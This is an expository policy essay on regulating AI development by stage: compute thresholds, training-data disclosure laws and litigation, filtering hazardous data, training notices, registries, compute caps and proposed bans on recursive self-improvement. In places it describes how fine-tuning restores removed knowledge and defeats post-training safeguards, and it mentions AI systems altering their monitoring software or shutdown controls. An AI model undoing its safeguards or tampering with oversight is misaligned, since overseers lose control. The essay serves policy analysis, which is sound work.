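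The 10²⁶ threshold can miss dangerous distilled models while covering more ordinary models as the price of computation falls. If that much computation costs $140 million today and the price halves every two years, it will cost under $9 million in eight years, and companies far from the frontier will be able to afford it. The revenue test will exempt the smaller companies from the heaviest duties, but a large retailer that trained its own shopping assistant could face all of them.

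#### Genetically modified crops

Europe already regulates genetically modified organisms according to how they are made. A 2001 directive requires a safety assessment and authorisation before anyone grows or sells one. It covers organisms whose genes have been altered in a way that doesn't happen naturally through mating or recombination. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which breeders had already used for decades. They cause random mutations, usually with radiation or chemicals, and keep the plants that turn out well.

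In 2001 the test worked fairly well, because genetic modification mostly meant inserting a gene from another species. Then came gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which could change a single chosen letter of a plant's DNA without leaving any foreign gene in it. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *Confédération paysanne*, that the exemption covered only methods of mutagenesis with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore needed full authorisation, while a plant with the same change produced by irradiating seeds did not, even though it would probably carry many other, unintended mutations.

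The court's decision was defensible, because the directive was meant to ensure caution about new methods and gene editing was new. But the trigger no longer separated riskier plants from safer ones. It had also become hard to check, because a laboratory that finds a small mutation often can't tell whether it came from gene editing, radiation or nature. Inspectors would have to rely on the breeder's records.

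The Commission proposed a reform in July 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, more than seven years after the ruling. Edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the rules, while those with more complex changes would remain under them. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would not qualify for the exemption, so coverage would depend on the trait as well as the technique. The Commission's proposal used a limit of 20 genetic changes to decide which plants were close enough to conventional ones. That limit is another proxy and may also become outdated.

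Canada uses the product as its trigger, regulating plants with novel traits however they were bred. A herbicide-tolerant canola therefore needs approval even if it was produced by chemical mutagenesis, an older technique. This fits the purpose better, but breeders have complained that they can't always tell in advance whether a trait will be judged novel.

For years, the US Department of Agriculture's authority over modified crops depended on whether the plant contained material from a plant pest, even though American officials describe their system as one that regulates products. Most early modified crops did contain such material, because scientists used a soil bacterium to carry in the new genes. The lawn company Scotts instead used a gene gun to insert genes from other plants into Kentucky bluegrass. In 2011 the department concluded that its rules did not cover the herbicide-tolerant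 grass.

A trigger based on compute resembles the European one because it concerns how a developer made the model. A rule like Canada's would depend on what the model can do, which is harder to establish than a plant's traits. A plant breeder can grow a few plants and observe the trait before selling any seed. A model's abilities vary with the tools and computing time it has, and developers can't measure them until training is well under way, which is too late to decide whether the rules on training apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them.

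### Who should change the number

A numerical proxy that developers can check is a better way to decide who must keep records and run tests than a definition they can't apply, even though the proxy will become outdated. Developers need to know before training starts whether the duties apply, and regulators need to be able to prove it. Both can still use an outdated threshold until the legislature replaces it. The argument for a proxy is much weaker if crossing the threshold is itself an offence, because a badly set threshold would then ban harmless work.

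The advantage depends on somebody updating the proxy, and the laws differ in who can do that. The Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the Act gives it and which the Parliament or the member states can veto. The American agencies can only advise on their statutory thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's new AI office must include any recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do so in its reports from 2029. New York's office can also write rules to implement the law, but it can't change the 10²⁶ figure, which is in the statute.

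California has good criteria for deciding who is covered. Its department must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether people outside the company could verify the result. An entity-based trigger would do well on the first two criteria, but would do well on the third only for companies that publish detailed accounts.

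Regulators could keep a threshold current by tying it to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. Regulators could plan around a steady number. However, a developer might not know the current record unless the regulator published it.

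A more serious problem with a moving threshold, including the EU's definition of systemic risk, is that it may stop covering models that are still dangerous. The European Commission says that the "most advanced models" are not a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. A model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon may be far behind the leading models in two years. Its developer could then argue that it is no longer among the most advanced, even though it would be just as much help with the weapon. A moving threshold therefore suits a law meant to give early warning of new dangers, but not one meant to control known dangers.

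An agency with technical staff should therefore be able to change the threshold, within a purpose written into law, because seven years is far too long to wait in this field. Like the EU, it should also be able to add a particular model that falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold or adding a model should be quick. Before raising the threshold, the agency should have to publish evidence that the models no longer covered are not dangerous, because the companies that would benefit will be asking for the change and may have supplied most of the information about it.

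## Rules for gathering data

Once a law specifies which developers it covers, the earliest step it can regulate is gathering data. Mistakes at this step are expensive to correct later. A developer can't delete one book from a finished model, because training has spread the book's influence across billions of weights. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the book.

Most training text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save copies. Website owners can leave instructions for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore them. Filtering software then strips out menus and advertisements, and finds duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of whole pages and counting the phrases that different pages share. Removing duplicates saves computation and also protects privacy, because a model trained on the same passage hundreds of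 times is more likely to memorise it, including any phone numbers it contains. Careful engineers also remove the questions from well-known tests, since a model trained on the answers will get scores that overstate its ability. Finally, engineers decide how much of each source to use.

| Activity | Records an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|
| Crawling the web | Addresses and dates of the pages, and each site's robots.txt instructions at the time |
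| Buying or licensing data | Contracts, including any limits on use |
| Filtering | The filter's code and settings, with samples of what it kept and what it removed |
| Removing duplicates | The method, and the number of documents before and after |
| Generating synthetic data | The model that wrote the data, and the instructions it received |
| Mixing the sources | Each source's share of the final data, and how often the model saw it |

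### What Europe requires

The public summaries of training content that the EU AI Act requires must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template has three parts. In the first, the provider describes the model and gives the rough size of its training data. For text, the choices are under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and over ten trillion. The second part covers the sources, which include public datasets, licensed material, web pages, users' data and synthetic data. For web pages, the provider must name the 10 percent of internet domains from which it took the most content, though small companies can name fewer. The third part covers how the provider respected copyright and removed illegal content.

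A newspaper could probably find itself on that list, but a photographer with a small website probably couldn't. The size bands are also so wide that a model trained on two billion tokens falls in the same band as one trained on nine trillion, which is 4,500 times as much text.

The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, which the Commission can request but the public does not see. It must explain where the data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and bias. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation unless their model poses systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary of their training data.

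Providers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the copyright holder has appropriately reserved the right, which for works online means in a machine-readable form. The policy must explain how the provider will find and respect these reservations, and the Act's preamble applies this duty wherever the training took place. This is fairly typical management-based regulation, with the typical gap that a reservation on a novelist's own website may not be attached to a copy of the novel that somebody else has posted.

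The Act's rules on data quality apply to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. These systems' data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for biases and gaps. These rules aren't yet in effect because the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

Rules requiring representative data would be hard to extend to general-purpose models. An inspector can compare a German recruitment tool's data with the people who apply for jobs in Germany. A model that writes poetry, diagnoses engine faults and translates Korean has no single purpose, so nobody can say which population its data should represent.

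### California's AB 2013

California's main data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets before making a system available to Californians. The statute lists twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a court order. They include:

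- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number and types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- how the developer cleaned it, and why
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

AB 2013 covers far more developers than SB 53 does. It has no threshold for compute or revenue, and it applies to free systems and to releases as far back as 2022 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A student who put a small image generator online would have to address the same twelve topics as OpenAI. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's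 general law against unfair competition.

The summaries published so far reveal little. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data across its systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings might find a source and a range of dates to check, but AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a list of individual works.

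### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law, AB 2013, on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day xAI posted a summary that it said gave away no trade secrets, according to PPC Land (2026), but it argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement against it while the case continued.

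The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and xAI argues that publishing a trade secret destroys it. In its appeal, the company says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found xAI's argument too general because the company hadn't claimed that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual.

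*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company's selection and combination of materials can be secret even if the materials themselves aren't. California replies more convincingly that the law requires only a high-level description and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to publish.

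The free-speech argument matters more for other AI laws. xAI says California is forcing it to speak, and wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. The state would then have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass this test. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied an intermediate test. Under that test, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point once both sides had produced more evidence.

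xAI also called the law too vague, since it never defines "dataset" or "data point". The judge noted that the company used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that the twelve topics made the duty fairly clear. This gives some support to the idea that lawmakers can describe the steps of development more easily than they can define AGI. But he left open whether data used in "development" means something different from data used in "training".

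Judge Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must still comply with AB 2013. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions could remain open for years.

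A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Supporters of the law told the magazine they thought this was unlikely. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, argued in a brief to the court that laws requiring accurate information about products should face a relaxed legal test, according to its page on *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

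Even a win for California might not fully protect those laws. Judge Bernal's reasoning depends on customers comparing products, but a safety framework mostly concerns people who may never use the model. Legislators could reduce the risk by having developers file sensitive details with an agency instead of publishing them. Judge Bernal distinguished reports to the government from direct disclosure to the public. In the Ninth Circuit, direct public disclosure generally faces strict scrutiny unless it counts as commercial speech. Confidential filing would also protect trade secrets, but the illustrator would learn nothing from it.

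### Removing dangerous knowledge

None of these laws requires a developer to exclude any material from its training data on the grounds that the material is dangerous. A legislature might want such a rule if removing hazardous text made models less able to cause harm.

The best evidence that it can comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For others, software first searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology. In some versions it removed every document it flagged. In others, a small language model checked the flagged documents and removed only those it classified as hazardous. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation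 needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. The wording of some questions gave away the answer, so the team also used a set without those questions. The filtered models did little better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The team also tried to put the knowledge back, as somebody who downloaded the weights might. They trained the filtered models further on hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pre-training, which often fail within a few dozen steps. By the formula for training compute, the largest attack used only about

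6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

less than a thousandth of what the original training took. Computing power would therefore not have stopped an attacker from going further, although finding enough suitable text might have.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model has access to the web. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the questions tested knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

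#### Moonshot's hacking data

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something similar in 2026 with a model about 400 times as large. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

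| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the version without the cuts beat K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and they reversed only about a sixth of that gain, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

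*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot unintentionally taught the model to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in its general mid-training data (used between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general coding tasks.

Filtering training data probably affects a model's abilities in biology and hacking differently because they depend on different kinds of knowledge. A model that has never read about a particular virus can't easily work out its properties, whereas finding a security flaw is a lot like finding any other bug. A developer could remove every document about hacking and still produce a model that hacks well because it is excellent at programming. When the filtering starts may also matter. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the start of pre-training, but K3.1 Pro is a further-trained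 version of Kimi K3, which may already have learned a good deal about security.

A duty to filter therefore looks more promising for hazardous biology than for hacking, especially when the developer intends to publish the weights. It should also require developers to measure the result, because Moonshot could have truthfully announced that it had removed its cyberattack data without mentioning the 81 percent. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison with and without the data, which would be informative but expensive because the developer has to train two versions. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they can't check the other score without the version that Moonshot didn't release.

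### What an inspector can check

Public summaries are too coarse to show whether a filter worked. Researchers who defended AB 2013 in court warned in their brief that undisclosed data can contain illegal material and leaked test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). But a developer could address all twelve topics in its summary without revealing either.

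Even detailed disclosures can be hard to verify. When Meta was sued over copyright, it identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Such lawsuits also give developers a reason to keep poor records, because plaintiffs can use a precise inventory of training data as evidence. A law that relies on such an inventory therefore has to require developers to keep one.

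An inspector with full access would still face the size of the data. Suppose Fenmoor, the imaginary developer from the comparison of two statutes, has 15 trillion tokens in ten billion documents. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to get through them. The inspector instead reads 10,000 documents chosen at random and finds nothing hazardous. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this: after *n* clean samples, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Here that is

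3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03 percent,

which still allows for up to three million hazardous documents. At 1,500 tokens each, they would hold 4.5 billion tokens, fifteen times as much text as the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

Software can search the whole collection, as Fenmoor's filter did, but someone has to check it for mistakes. An inspector would learn more by reading documents that the filter almost removed than by reading a random sample. The inspector would also have to keep the removed documents secret, because a single file of material judged too dangerous for a model would be very useful to a terrorist.

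Synthetic data makes it harder to say where gathering ends. If Fenmoor filters its web pages carefully and then has an unfiltered model write a trillion tokens of chemistry lessons, some of what it removed may come back in different words. An inspector would therefore also need to know how that model was trained. Distillation raises the same problem. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data, but not which model wrote it.

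Rules for gathering data fit reinforcement learning even less well, because the model learns more from its own attempts at tasks than from texts. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro this way across "hundreds of downstream domains". A developer could count each task as one data point, or each of the thousands of attempts, but an inspector could infer little from either number about what the model had learned. The inspector would need to see the tasks and the rules for scoring them, which are records of training.

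## Rules for training

Frontier developers have to reserve thousands of chips and a lot of electricity before a training run, so they can notify a government in advance. A law could require only this notice. It could also require developers to protect the unfinished model from theft, test it at set points and keep records, or it could forbid the run until an agency approves it. European rules include all of these measures except approval, which no law in Europe or the United States requires.

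### Telling the government

Developers covered by the EU AI Act's two-week notice duty must send the European Commission evidence that their model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ operations. They can continue training without waiting for an answer.

The United States had a wider reporting requirement for about fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to order companies to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and their safety test results. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. It also covered owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to finish a 10²⁶ training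 run in under twelve days at full speed.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover plans for the next six months. It never finished the rule, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. None of the three state laws passed since then requires developers to announce a training run in advance.

#### Registering models

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that governments can't regulate what they don't know about. Americans must register cars, pesticides and securities offerings, but not AI models. China has registries for algorithms and chatbots.

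Under a scheme that Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, a developer would register its most advanced models before deploying them in the country. It would disclose each model's size, training compute and data sources, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the risks. It would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. The disclosures would go only to the government, which would use them to build its own expertise.

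Hadfield suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government's knowledge ended there. She didn't claim that danger began at that point. This avoids much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to compute thresholds, because a registry doesn't need evidence that the models above its threshold are especially dangerous.

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work. Foreign developers would then need to register to find customers. The government could suspend a registration, and buyers would then have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that software might check a model's status every time a customer sends it a request.

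The off-switch would work fairly well on a model that a company sells over the internet. It would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights, and a regulator might hesitate to use it on a model that hospitals relied on. The scheme also starts at deployment, so it would not cover the training run or any earlier use inside the company. To learn about training, a legislature would have to require registration sooner.

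Hadfield describes the laws she wants as "constitutive and process-based rather than substantive", meaning that they create the institutions and procedures through which a government can later make rules. Regulating the steps of development is "process-based" in a different sense. Her registry would involve some of both, because a developer would need to keep track of how it trained a model to fill in the form. New York's disclosure statement is a modest version of this registry, but it registers large developers rather than their models.

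### Checks, security and records

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory must have its safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework lists the points during development when the signatory will run quick evaluations. The signatory can set these points by time, compute or stage of training, and it must do a fuller assessment before release. It also decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and promises not to proceed with development if the risk is higher. This is management-based regulation, because the signatory chooses both the checkpoints and the acceptable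 risk.

Tests scheduled only by the amount of computation can be weeks apart. Suppose Fenmoor promises to test its model each time the total computation has quadrupled, starting from 10²⁴ operations. On the way to 10²⁶, it would test at 4 × 10²⁴, 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵. Nearly half the run falls between the second and third tests. If the whole run takes 116 days, the model could go untested for eight weeks, so Fenmoor would do better to add a test every two weeks.

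Signatories also have to protect unreleased weights against outsiders and their own staff. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied it halfway through training could finish training it elsewhere and ignore every later duty. California makes large developers explain how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard for that security.

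The AI Act requires developers to document their training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is meant to optimise, and the compute and energy used. Signatories keep their documents for ten years. The entry on what the model is meant to optimise is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring developers to document the scoring rules used in reinforcement learning, but a developer could answer it in a sentence.

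### Asking permission

Several American proposals would go further and require a licence. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act, under which a new federal agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab, and employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays these details from CNBC's account of a summary of the bill.

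The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency to approve training runs above a certain size, and gives one billion parameters as an example. That threshold is so low that even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed approval.

An agency that licenses a training run before it starts can also judge only the plan and the company, because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. American nuclear regulators faced a similar difficulty with new power stations, and for decades they issued one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to operate it. An AI agency could likewise approve the start of a run and decide later, based on test results, whether it may continue.

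### Caps on compute

The strictest way to regulate training is to forbid runs above a certain size, however careful the developer. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes two limits in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*. One would cap the total computation that goes into producing any model's output at 10²⁷ operations, and the other would cap the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers would report totals above 10²⁵ operations. Chipmakers could help enforce the limits by building in hardware that reports a chip's location, restricts which other chips it can connect to, or stops it when a licence runs out.

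Aguirre intends these caps mainly to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. He doubts that a cap would stop AGI unless it were very low, so he would manage AGI through licences and strict liability for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty with a much lower limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used 38 times the 10²⁴ limit. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and would rather brake now because nobody knows where the edge is.

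| Training compute | Law or proposal | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft treaty | Monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notice and heavier duties |
| 10²⁵ | Aguirre's plan | Reports |
| 10²⁶ | US order of 2023, rescinded | Reports |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's plan | Ban |

The treaty would set up an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency and put AI chips in places it could watch. In the version that Scher described, this covered anyone with computing power equal to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost $200,000 to $300,000. Eight H100s running for a year at 40 percent of their top speed complete about

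8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²³ operations,

so an owner just under the line would need about ten years to reach the banned size.

Scher thinks inspectors could find large data centres easily, because each H100 chip uses about as much power as a home and 50,000 of them use as much as a town. He also estimates that about three factories make the key component of all these chips, which would make new chips fairly easy to track. He is much less sure about small data centres. Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which hampers a large training run but hardly affects a chatbot. This would stop working if engineers learned to train well over slow connections.

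#### How the lines age

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁸ operations today, ten times Aguirre's limit, would need about 3.7 × 10²⁶ in three years and would be legal. Aguirre accepts that the caps may have to fall, or that compute may eventually stop being a useful measure. Cheaper chips create a separate problem, because the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips.

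MIRI proposes banning research that improves the algorithms. Scher points to the US Atomic Energy Act, under which some ideas about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment someone has them. He calls verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points, because people can work on algorithms almost anywhere. The written proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also concedes that new development methods could make the treaty less effective.

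A limit based on test scores can become outdated even faster. PauseAI campaigners have proposed banning the training of any model that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or is expected to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent in March 2023, so the proposed limit was roughly the best score AI could then achieve.

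In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 scored 88.5 percent while staying under the other two limits, on parameters and compute. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 90 percent and could run on a single data-centre chip. The test-score limit would therefore have banned a model that many small companies could run. The test also couldn't measure how much more dangerous the best models had become, since scores can't exceed 100 percent. Campaigners accept that their limits may prove too strict or too loose, and would rather err towards strictness. That makes sense if the alternative is extinction, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which models above 86 percent deserve attention.

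### Banning AI that builds better AI

The shorter bill that Representative Casar wants would ban this activity, which he calls recursive self-improvement, or RSI. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and later called such a bill "a really important priority" that might win Republican support, Reason reported. Khanna's planned bill would also ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and the new agency approves.

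Both proposals forbid an activity, so a court would have to decide how much of the improvement work the AI did, rather than whether a model was generally intelligent. The AI's share would have been easy to judge in 2020, when people wrote nearly all the code. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, according to gentic.news.

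Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Code is only part of research, however. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

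#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI research and development. The work inside the company began on 12 August and lasted eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, which put in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

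The main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, including scores of unreleased models. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in the index, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
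| Result when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80 percent |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but the 80 percent figure was a guess. If the two central figures are right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI raised this to 2 times. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so the effect on messier work is less certain.

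METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. But researchers reported "signs of life" that it might soon be able to, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A permanent duty to report such evidence confidentially, as in Hadfield's registry, would let the government see it without revealing it to competitors.

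#### Choosing what to forbid

Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It applies when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research plausibly explains the increase. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

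In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the test for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not work on the review.

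These people had far better evidence about the number than a court is likely to get, and they still disagreed. A company can accept that disagreement in a voluntary framework, where exceeding the threshold leads to more precautions. But the number would be a poor basis for a prison sentence, especially when METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3.

A California bill would instead cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state would need a rule for deciding which computation counts as self-improvement. For example, if Claude designs an experiment that makes training more stable, the result might serve both safety and speed. METR had planned to check how Anthropic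 divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

The clearest version would forbid particular acts. For example, no AI system could start a large training run, change the code or scoring rules of a run in progress, or alter the software that monitors it, unless a named employee had reviewed the decision. An engineer would know whether she had obeyed this rule, and the logs would show it. But she might approve changes without reading them, especially if she had to review eight times as much code in the same hours.

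Such a rule is much easier to define than AGI, but it would forbid little of what Anthropic does now, because people still direct the most important work. It would hardly slow the doubling that METR measured. A rule broad enough to slow it would have to restrict coding assistants that every frontier lab uses daily. Casar's bill will be easy to draft if its purpose is to keep people in charge of research. If the purpose is to slow progress, the drafters will need some measure of how much help is too much, the same difficulty they already have with "greatly accelerate".

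### Training without a clear end

All these rules are harder to apply when a developer can't say where one training run ends and the next begins. A company may pre-train one base model, make a dozen versions of it through reinforcement learning, and later start another round from the best one, much as Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3. The EU treats these later changes as part of the same model's life cycle, so the original notice may describe something very different from the model in use two years later.

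Continual learning would remove the end of the run altogether. Suppose Fenmoor releases a model with a trillion parameters after 9 × 10²⁵ operations of training, just below the American threshold. Every night the model updates its weights using ten billion tokens of that day's conversations. Each update takes

6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²² operations,

so the model passes 10²⁶ after about 167 days. Nobody at Fenmoor decided to train a frontier model that day, and its safety tests describe weights that it replaced months ago.

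Each customer might also have a separate copy that learns from that customer's work. Thousands of different models could soon exist, each changed too little to count as new under the EU's one-third rule. If a copy at a chemical company learned something dangerous, it would have done so using Fenmoor's learning software and the customer's work, so a law would need to specify which of the two companies had to test it.

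American medical device law offers a partial solution. Since 2022 Congress has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so that the maker can update its software within agreed limits without applying again. An AI law could require a similar plan, with regular tests, a maximum amount of learning between them, and saved versions that the developer can restore. Such a plan is simpler for software that looks for tumours, because a hospital can check its accuracy against known cases. A general-purpose model could keep the same test scores while learning something the tests didn't cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest periodic duties on the company, which would at least prevent Fenmoor from avoiding new tests by claiming that it was still the same model.

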